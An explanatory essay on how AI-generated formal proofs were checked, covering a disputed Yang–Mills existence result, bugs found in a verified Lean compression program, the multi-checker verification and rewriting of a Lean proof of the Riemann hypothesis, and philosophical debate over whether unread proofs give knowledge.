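This is weak evidence that the other 200 statements are right. Shen and colleagues mostly compared the theorems with descriptions in the Lean files. Nobody had independently checked those descriptions against the manuscripts, and human experts have not yet confirmed the judgments.

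### Yang–Mills: what counts as existence?

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) sets out the two parts of the prize problem. A solver must prove that the quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

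On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks. OpenAI did not prove the mass gap. The announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the written proof to September 9 and the completed Lean version to October 16.

Before releasing the proof, OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists: David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On November 10 they accepted that the model had solved the existence part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They didn't need to understand it to judge the formal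 statement, since Lean had checked the steps.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects that this is the wrong kind of existence. The official problem description, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, excludes "weak existence" as a solution unless the solver also proves other properties of the theory, such as a mass gap and the axioms a quantum field theory should satisfy.

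To see what weak existence means, suppose someone approximates the theory on a grid of points in a finite box, then makes the grid finer and the box larger. A compactness argument can show that some sequence of these approximations has a limit, but another sequence might have a different one. Similarly, in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the odd-numbered terms have the limit 0 and the even-numbered terms have the limit 1, so there is a limit only after one chooses which terms to keep. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying OpenAI's proof acknowledges that it doesn't show the limit is unique as the box grows.

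Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* calls the claim that OpenAI solved half of the prize problem "simply untrue". The wording of the official description supports this view. In the committee's favour, Jaffe helped write that description, and it makes an exception for results that establish enough other properties of the limit. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the properties OpenAI proved are strong enough.

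The result can be important even if Woit is right about the prize. Jaffe and Witten wrote that a detailed construction of the theory on a finite space would already be a major breakthrough, and Witten called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone".

Neither side's case depends on a mistake in the Lean proof, so checking the proof with another kernel would not settle the dispute. Comparator wouldn't either, because there is no agreed formal statement to give it. Woit had pointed out in *Formalization of QFT?*, a March 2026 post, that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. He also complained that the committee's assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. That check is necessary, but someone must also decide whether those claims answer the prize problem.

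Outsiders could not judge that at first. The committee released the Lean code in November but kept the written proof private until later that month, saying it wanted to check an important claim first. Woit argued that OpenAI had already publicized the claim, so the delay only stopped others from challenging it. I think he is right, because more readers would have helped most with the disputed question of what the theorem means.

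### The same problem in programs

For a program, the statement to check is its specification, which can be correct but incomplete. LambdaClass gives the example of a theorem that a sorting function returns a list of the same length as its input. A function that returned every list unchanged would satisfy that theorem. Requiring only that the output be in order would not be enough either, because a function that always returned an empty list would meet that requirement.

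The verified compression program from the previous section, lean-zip, is a more realistic example. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that never made anything smaller could also satisfy this theorem, although the developers proved other facts about the compression format.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent wouldn't give up on finding faults. It ran 16 testing programs for about 19 hours. The fault it found in Lean's runtime was in the code that reserves memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but for the largest possible 64-bit value of n this sum wraps around to 23. The runtime can then write far more data than fits in the space it reserved.

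The agent found another fault in lean-zip itself, in the part that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes. lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas the standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual file. The developers had proved no theorems about this part of lean-zip. Extending the round-trip theorem to archives would not necessarily have helped, because it would cover only files that lean-zip produces, and lean-zip would not produce a file with a false size. They would have needed a separate theorem about how the program handles malicious files.

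## How the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as input and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, as well as at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the other points have real part 1/2. Mathematicians care because the zeros determine how accurately a standard formula estimates the number of primes below n. For example, the formula gives about 78,628 primes below one million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of n.

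Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude. On November 20, 2026, he published a four-page note with a link to the proof, which existed only as Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge admitted that the proof used mathematics he did not fully understand. Nobody could have refereed it by asking the author about every unclear line, as Katz did with Wiles's proof.

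Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), with four questions to ask before believing a theorem because Lean has checked it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement on November 21, which IT之家 (2026) printed in full. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published a log of his own checks.

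### Is the statement right?

Alpöge did not have to write a formal statement, because Mathlib already had one:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, although Mathlib assigns it a value, as it does for 1/0.

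A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. When s has real part above 1, zeta is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + …, and only one differentiable function extends this sum to all the other complex numbers except 1. Mathlib contains proofs that its function agrees with the sum and is differentiable everywhere except at 1, so that function must be zeta. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented the formal statement in a journal 16 months before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof.

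Other theorems are harder to judge. Buzzard gave a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. He also discussed the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considered the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement was right. If a faulty definition had dropped a real group from the list, the theorem would have been false and Axiom could not have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence against the opposite mistake, because the theorem might still be true with an extra group on the list.

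Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of them, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means building all of its proof objects, which requires unusual hardware for very long projects. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On his own computer, he had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated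 part of the machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

The Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. By the day after the release, dozens of people had reported compiling it without errors, and all had produced the same export file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a separate rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, produced an identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. The same code could not have produced a different file, so people with small computers could rely on other people's checks of that file.

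### Does it prove that statement?

A library can contain the correct statement of a theorem and still prove a different statement with a similar name. To rule this out, community members wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in the checker con-leche. Both confirmed that he had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

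The library has five main theorems, some of which go beyond the original hypothesis to cover Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that help to count primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, …, whose terms all leave the same remainder on division by 4. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the proof does not cover the many other L-functions that mathematicians study. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland confirmed all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. If the proof had simply assumed the hypothesis somewhere, that assumption would have been a fourth axiom.

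### Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

In July, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had passed both Lean's official kernel and an old version of nanoda. The verifiers therefore ran several checkers on the Riemann proof. They used the export file, so no malicious code in Alpöge's library could interfere. HeadTopics and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) describe the state of Sutherland's log on about November 22:

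| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Each of the 175,187 modules separately | Accepted |
| Official kernel | The complete export | Still running |
| nanoda | The complete export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | The complete export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Each of the 175,187 modules separately | Accepted |

Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of calculation steps, but they passed after Sutherland raised it. The times are presumably for a machine running many processors at once, since con-leche takes 17 minutes of processor time for Mathlib alone. The joint statement from the day before already listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, so someone else may have finished that run first.

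The communities also ran con-ron and several checkers written by outsiders in other programming languages. The results from con-leche and con-ron are the most valuable, because both programs have proofs of correctness. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks independently and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

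Before these checks were complete, James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 percent confident in the proof, according to a newspaper article excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Hales's referees needed four years to become that confident about the Kepler conjecture. Maynard's main concern was whether Lean had verified the intended statement, and the two comparison tools settled that within a day.

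The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules for the million-dollar prize require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Making the proof shorter

Alpöge expected from the start that others would improve on his version, and predicted in his note that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He later said the code obviously contained a lot of junk. Only one of its 175,187 files had any comments.

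Volunteers first tried to remove unneeded code automatically, in a project called rh-trim. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. But deleting everything that the main theorems did not depend on would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

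Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic succeeded by rewriting the proof with Claude. On November 25 they published two versions:

| | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not separately reported | about 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable version | about 300,000 | about 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact version | about 76,000 | about 113,000 | 792 |

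Sernau described the method only briefly. He replaced definitions with what they stood for until he had one long, flat proof, looked for steps he could simplify, and then put the result back into definitions. This exposed repetition spread across many files, which rh-trim could not remove because each copy was in use. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which let him drop everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a problem about number systems built from roots of 1.

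The final argument alone took up more than a million lines of the original, about 15 times the length of the whole compact version, so Sernau's team must have shortened the central reasoning as well as the background. Even the 76,000-line version may be much longer than necessary. One commenter had been rewriting the proof with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, and claimed to have finished about 70% of it in 35,000 lines. At that rate the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines.

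Shortening a written proof is risky because an editor may remove something the argument needs. With a formal proof, anyone can keep the statement fixed and rerun the kernel after each change. The new versions prove the same five theorems as the original and passed comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished his own check of the compact version on November 26. The new code also takes much less computing to check. If Mathlib is already installed, an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can compile it in one or two hours.

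Line counts exaggerate the improvement for human readers, because a programmer can make code more compact by leaving more for the computer to work out. The readable version is about four times as long as the compact one because it spells more out and includes a guide to the code. At 10 seconds a line, reading its code full-time would take about 21 weeks, compared with five weeks for the compact version. Most mathematicians would probably still learn more from the longer one. Nobody had read either version from beginning to end when Sernau's team released them.

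### Lines of Lean per page

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of its informal version. Around 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured it by comparing compressed files and found values of about four. Recent AI-written proofs have much higher factors.

The Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebra and geometry, is a good test because it proves most of what it uses. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that Axiom's AI agents turned the project's 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,090 lines per page. If a page has 40 lines of text, the formal version is about 52 times as long.

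For Fermat's Last Theorem, the ratio is far higher. Wiles's two 1995 papers, one written with Taylor, total 129 pages, so 13 million lines of Lean would be about 100,000 per page. But those papers cite a large body of earlier work without proving it, whereas Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a formal proof can build only on the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized. Claude had to prove the rest, and it followed a simplified version of the argument, so the pages and the lines cover quite different material. According to Anthropic, about 2.5 million of the lines were automatically generated boilerplate.

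The ratio of lines of code to written pages also depends on how someone writes the code. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has produced a 1,155-page account of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. For each page of his account, the original proof has about 15,000 lines, the readable version has 260 and the compact version has 66. The ratio can vary by a factor of more than 200 for a single theorem, so it is nearly useless for estimating how long a written proof would be.

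Alpöge's announcement mentioned 250,000 pages, and several newspapers repeated the figure, but on November 23 he said that it had been a joke. A printout of the code would take roughly that many pages at 70 lines per page. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expected that mathematicians could reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 pages, or perhaps fewer than 1,000.

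Formal proofs can also be shortened by citing published theorems without proving them, as papers do. On November 29, Axiom announced an extension of Alpöge's method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. Its Lean code assumes three published theorems as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those three. Someone still has to check that the axioms match the published theorems. If an axiom is slightly stronger than the theorem it stands for, the conclusion may not follow from anything mathematicians have proved.

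### Writing the proof out for people

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said soon after the release that no human understood the proof yet. Rubinstein started writing an explanation with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Its second version, dated November 22, is 265 pages long but incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can easily follow.

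Rubinstein has also broken the main argument down into 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations, and with theta functions, which are infinite sums with many symmetries. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. In a simple case, a whole number that is divisible by a million and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be zero. The proof uses a much more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size to obtain the estimates that lead to the 1/2 in the hypothesis.

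Longer accounts soon followed. A project called rh-lean-roadmap published a 1,687-page account, in addition to Naskręcki's 1,155-page one. At the University of Zagreb, a team led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the code into an article within days. Slijepčević told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that his team had also given the proof a much clearer logical structure.

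AI systems did much of the work on these accounts, and Root.cz notes that the two longest had not yet had a full independent review by people. Lean checked only the code, so the translation could still contain mistakes. Such a mistake would not cast doubt on the theorem, but it could mislead someone who wanted to use the method elsewhere. Links from the text to the code let readers who doubt a step look up what Lean accepted.

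A proof can become much shorter once experts understand it. OpenAI's October release included a 49-page proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarized the argument in half a page. Such a summary is enough only for specialists, who can supply the missing steps, but they are also the people most likely to notice if the argument can prove something new.

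### A 940-page draft by one person

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on the generalized Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. He was aiming for a more general result than Alpöge's, for a family of functions that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser at Stanford, had been reading the draft for months, and they expected to spend another year on it. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft on his blog. Conrad said that if they had stayed silent, people would have concluded that mathematical creativity now requires AI. He also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

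A specialist spending an hour on each page could read Masullo's draft in about six months, and could ask him about anything unclear. But nobody yet knows whether the proof works. Conrad considered it credible and without major gaps, while Masullo said the draft was not fit for submission. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. He did not give details or say whether he thought the strategy was sound.

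The draft also lacks a crucial step. Masullo derives a formula that connects the zeros with arithmetic data and wants to use it to show where the zeros can be. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 contains only a note to state and prove the main theorems about their location. In a Lean project, a theorem with its proof left out would have shown up in the list of axioms.

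## Whether an unread proof gives knowledge

When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody understood it. Mathematicians accepted the theorem because they had checked the formal statement and run several programs on the proof. Philosophers have argued for almost fifty years about whether such checks are enough to know a theorem is true, and whether this is the same kind of knowledge people get from reading a proof.

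Much of the argument uses the old distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge. People know something a priori if their justification doesn't depend on observation, as with 7 + 5 = 12, and empirically, or a posteriori, if it does, as with the boiling point of water. Philosophers traditionally held that proofs give knowledge that is both a priori and certain. *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* points out that earlier opponents of this view, such as John Stuart Mill and W. V. Quine, mostly started from general theories of knowledge, whereas Thomas Tymoczko started from an actual proof.

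### Tymoczko's argument

Tymoczko published his argument in 1979, three years after Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem by computer. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct it roughly like this:

1. A proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
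3. People believe the results of those calculations because they trust computers, and this trust rests on experience, like a scientist's trust in an instrument.
4. The proof therefore includes an experiment, and the four colour theorem is the first mathematical proposition that people know a posteriori.

Tymoczko thought philosophers would have to change what they mean by "proof" and give up four common beliefs: that people know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it uses proofs and never experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

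He also pointed out that no computer had ever printed the complete proof that the configurations were reducible. The programs had reported success, and people inferred from the reports that a proof existed.

### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, and that whether something is a proof doesn't depend on whether people can survey it. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a student can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. The same is true if a computer uses ordinary methods to write a proof that nobody can follow. The computer may have made an error, but that would make the proof incorrect, not a new kind of proof.

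Long proofs written by people support Teller's view. Cook (1998), in *4CT vs FLT*, observed that probably no single mathematician had read and checked the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and asked whether that proof was more convincing than the four colour proof. If a proof had to be surveyable by one person, the classification would fail too, for reasons that have little to do with computers.

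Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko could accept this and still say that people believe in the proof for empirical reasons. This was a serious point in 1976, when the programs' reports were the main evidence that the reducibility proofs existed. It is weaker for a proof in Lean, because the proof object exists as a file and a sceptic can inspect any line of it. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson 2023) adds that a proof written in a proof assistant is formalizable, because someone has already formalized it, and that some formal proofs are also surveyable.

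### Whether running a program is an experiment

In 1987 Stuart Shanker, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, went further than Tymoczko. He agreed that a proof must be surveyable, but concluded that Appel and Haken had only described an experiment and had not proved the theorem. Secco and Pereira reply that the description of a program is also a rule for carrying out the calculation. They argue that readers need to survey this rule but don't need a record of every step the computer took.

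Shelley Stillwell described a difference between proofs and experiments that also counts against calling the computer's work an experiment. If two people each toss a coin 100 times and get different numbers of heads, neither has to be wrong. But if they multiply 317 by 44 and one gets 13,948 while the other gets 13,848, at least one has made a mistake. A computer's calculation is like the multiplication in this respect.

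However, the belief that a particular calculation went correctly may be empirical. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that this is true of calculations in general. Someone who multiplies on paper has to believe that they made no slip and read their own figures correctly. If they are right, people relied on empirical beliefs of this kind long before computers, and the four colour theorem was not the first theorem known a posteriori.

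This reply supports Tymoczko as much as it undermines him, because it makes much of mathematics partly empirical. Dag Prawitz accepted that people who rely on a computer to establish a theorem know it only a posteriori. But he did not think this made the theorem less certain, since a computer's report that it has found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. The best-known error in the four colour proof, for example, was in the part that people had checked by hand. Tymoczko's claim about certainty therefore fails even if he was right that the knowledge is empirical.

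### Memory, testimony and machines

Tyler Burge defended the traditional view in papers from 1993 and 1998. He distinguished what justifies a belief from what a person merely needs in order to hold it. A reader who uses a lemma from line 10 at line 50 of a proof needs memory to do so, but "I remember proving the lemma" is not an extra premise of the argument. Memory only keeps the lemma available, along with its original justification.

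Burge argued that if someone presents a claim as true and we understand it, we may accept it unless we have a stronger reason not to. On his view, a priori knowledge can therefore pass from one person to another. He extended the argument to computers.

Burge's point about memory is convincing. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so hardly any proof would give a priori knowledge if relying on memory made that knowledge empirical. The argument is less convincing for computers, because we often have reasons to doubt them. AI systems can write fluent proofs that are wrong, so understanding an AI system's claim is not enough to justify accepting it. Lean's kernel is far more reliable, but the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture gave people a reason to doubt it too. They responded by repairing the faults and running more checkers. Burge could say that the repairs and extra checks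 only remove a doubt and don't support the theorem, but that seems strained when people would not have accepted the theorem without them.

In 2007 Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord defended a priori knowledge in a different way, by distinguishing finding a proof from checking it. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem had to trust programs written specially for that problem. A small general-purpose program could check Gonthier's later formal proof, so readers could ignore how he had found it. Without making any observations, a person can understand why that program accepts only valid proofs.

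The distinction between finding a proof and checking it has held up well, and everyone who uses a proof assistant relies on it. But someone can understand the program without knowing whether a particular chip ran it correctly. Likewise, nobody knows a priori that their own brain worked properly while they read a proof. Both kinds of checking can give a priori knowledge if we treat the reliability of brains and chips as a background condition, and both are partly empirical if we count it as part of the evidence. Tymoczko needed human checking to be a priori and machine checking to be empirical, but the replies to him leave little reason to accept this difference.

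### Checking each step and grasping the whole

Following a proof is still different from only seeing that a program accepted it. O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability helps describe the difference. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko switched between similar meanings, sometimes treating surveying as checking every step and sometimes as taking in the whole proof at a glance.

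| Proof | Has one person checked every step? | Does anyone grasp how the whole works? |
|---|---|---|
| A short textbook proof | Yes | Yes |
| Four colour theorem, 1976 | No | Yes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Probably not | Specialists do, in outline |
| Riemann hypothesis, at its release | No | No |

The four colour proof is in the second row because its plan is simple. A reader can understand why Appel and Haken's list of configurations would prove the theorem, even without checking any of them. People could not survey the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis in either sense, so it is a harder case than the one Tymoczko discussed.

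Edwin Coleman argued in 2009 that long proofs are not special, because nearly every proof is long if we include the earlier results it cites. Mathematicians can handle this length because the justification is spread across a written record, and they can look up any part of it. This describes ordinary mathematics well, but being able to look something up is not always enough. Anyone could open the files in Alpöge's proof, but almost none of the files had comments explaining what they were for.

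### Formal proofs that nobody has written

Mathematicians agreed about most theorems long before anyone could write formal proofs of them. Jody Azzouni explained this in 2004 by arguing that an ordinary proof indicates a formal one. In his view, trained readers who find the ordinary proof convincing are recognizing that a mechanically checkable version exists. Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon, argued similarly in 2021 that judging an informal proof correct amounts to judging that a formal proof exists, even if the reader doesn't think of it that way.

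This view would explain why mathematicians mostly agree about which steps are false, since they would all be tracking the same formal standard.

Yehuda Rav thought that filling the gaps in a proof could go on without any theoretical limit. If a reader doesn't see why B follows from A, the author can insert a step between them. Another reader may then not see why the new step follows from A, so the author inserts one more. In a formal system, this process ends when each step is a single use of a rule, but nobody can tell from the informal proof how many steps that will take.

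Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, turned this difficulty into an argument against Azzouni, using Fermat's Last Theorem as the example:

1. Let L be the number of steps in the shortest formal proof of the theorem in standard set theory.
2. Let M be a number of steps that no physical device could ever finish checking. To get M, Pelc multiplied the number of elementary particles in the observable universe by the number of Planck times left before the universe runs down. A Planck time is about 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds, and he assumed that no step could take less.
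3. If L is greater than M, nobody could ever check a formal proof, so its existence could not make anyone more confident.
4. Nobody had given any upper limit for L, so nobody knew whether it was greater than M.
5. Therefore nobody could gain confidence in Fermat's Last Theorem from the claim that its ordinary proof indicates a formal one.

Step 4 is no longer true for this theorem, because computers have now checked a formal proof of it in Lean. A machine with 96 cores, each performing ten billion operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in a year, whereas a single particle that took one Planck time per step would finish 10<sup>43</sup> steps in one second. Lean's logic is not standard set theory, but Pelc said that any system in normal use would do. He also limited his conclusion to what people knew at the time.

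The argument still applies to theorems that nobody has formalized, but its standard is too strict, because people can have good evidence about the length of a formal proof without being able to prove a limit on it. Many theorems now have formal proofs, all short enough for ordinary computers to check. This is a reason to expect the same of similar theorems, although people tend to formalize the easier ones first.

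The rest of Pelc's paper now supports formal proof. He imagined journals requiring a formal proof of up to 1,000 steps with every theorem, with earlier theorems allowed as single steps. A public program would check each proof. Rav had denied that a computer's approval would make anyone more confident in a theorem. Pelc disagreed, and thought that only the length of formal proofs made the scheme impossible. His example was a mathematician who wants to use a little-known result from a distant field but has no time to read its proof, and who could use it much more safely if a computer had approved it.

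### What convinces people

Mathematicians accepted Fermat's Last Theorem for about three decades before it had a formal proof, so they can't have been relying on one. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) make this point against Azzouni and Avigad, and argue that logicians designed formal systems to describe the arguments that mathematicians already accepted. A formal system can expose a weakness in an argument, as an engineer's model can in a bridge, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

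They are right about Wiles's proof, which people believed because readers such as Katz had gone through it line by line. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first and justified belief in the theorem before there was an informal proof to read. People are now deriving informal explanations from it. Azzouni and Avigad can still be right about what makes a proof correct, as long as they don't also claim that this is always what convinces people.

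Kenny Easwaran argued in 2009 that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that any relevant expert can become convinced just by considering the steps. He used this to explain why mathematicians resist some arguments that are almost certain to be right. For example, an author might say that a large number is prime because it passed 50 randomly chosen tests, each of which a non-prime number would fail at least three quarters of the time. A reader can repeat the calculations, but has to take the author's word that the tests were chosen at random and not because the number would pass them.

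No expert could consider every step of a 17-million-line proof, so it is not transferable in this sense. It also doesn't meet Schleicher's (2024) working definition of a proof, "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". But transferability matters because it means readers don't have to rely on the author's word, and they don't have to rely on it for a formal proof either. A sceptic can run any checker on the proof, or write a new one. In this respect it is better than Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, which experts can read but still disagree about.

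### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

In a 1994 essay, the Fields medallist William Thurston said he thought the dispute over the four colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. People also wanted to understand the proof. He compared them to new computer users who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want it. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) similarly says that everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, but that no proof lets a reader see why four colours are always enough.

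A theorem can be very useful even if nobody understands its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", such as limits on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. Once the hypothesis had a proof, they could drop the "if" without understanding any of Alpöge's code. Pelc's mathematician who borrows a result from a distant field benefits in the same way.

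Weatherall and Wolfson put much more weight on understanding. They argue that being correct is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean doing what mathematicians want proofs to do. Correctness is not sufficient because a program could prove endless theorems that interest nobody. They also give examples of fruitful mistakes to show that it is not necessary. In one, Henri Poincaré wrongly claimed that a certain algebraic test was enough to identify a three-dimensional sphere. He then found another space that passes the test, and this led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which inspired a century of important work.

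Weatherall and Wolfson are right that correctness is not sufficient. Their examples of mistakes show less, because Poincaré's claim became valuable after he discovered it was false, and nobody could safely have used it as a theorem. They accept that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments. They also say that a sound proof by an AI system has value only through what it contributes to mathematicians' shared work. This is reasonable only if such contributions include reliable results that people use without understanding why they are true.

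### The 2026 debate

AI systems made this distinction a practical problem in early 2026. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, describes a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started the project in 2024, and volunteers later joined. The company Math Inc. contributed in November 2025, then stopped communicating and finished the formal proof using its AI system Gauss.

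Avigad called the formal proof "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. The volunteers wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library that others could use, whereas AI-written proofs tended to be long and narrowly focused. They feared that people would lose interest in improving the code once Math Inc. had announced success. The company later agreed to share credit and help revise the code.

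Avigad's judgment depends on the theorem already having a trusted proof. A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be very valuable on its own, because there is no other proof.

The mathematician David Bessis was more pessimistic in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He argued that mathematicians' real product is understanding, but that they have mostly rewarded one another for proving theorems. This worked while proving hard theorems usually required new ideas. If AI systems can produce proofs without ideas that people can use, the rewards will go to the wrong work. He expected formal mathematics to split into a readable library and another, which he called "Mathslop", full of correct proofs that nobody has understood.

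Bessis also imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars to produce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. The actual proof was more than eight times as long, but people quickly shortened it and began to explain it, so it didn't stay unreadable. Fame and AI tools can evidently give people an incentive, which Bessis thought they would lack, to clean up such a proof. Neither guarantees that the proof of an obscure theorem will get the same treatment. Bessis and the builders of Mathlib want definitions and lemmas that other people can reuse, and shortening a proof doesn't necessarily produce them.

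In another essay that August, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) wrote that AI was turning mathematicians into philosophers because they had to decide what they valued. He was more worried about mathematics losing its role in other fields. If scientists and engineers ask an AI system for answers instead of using mathematics to understand their own work, they will have little reason to consult mathematicians.

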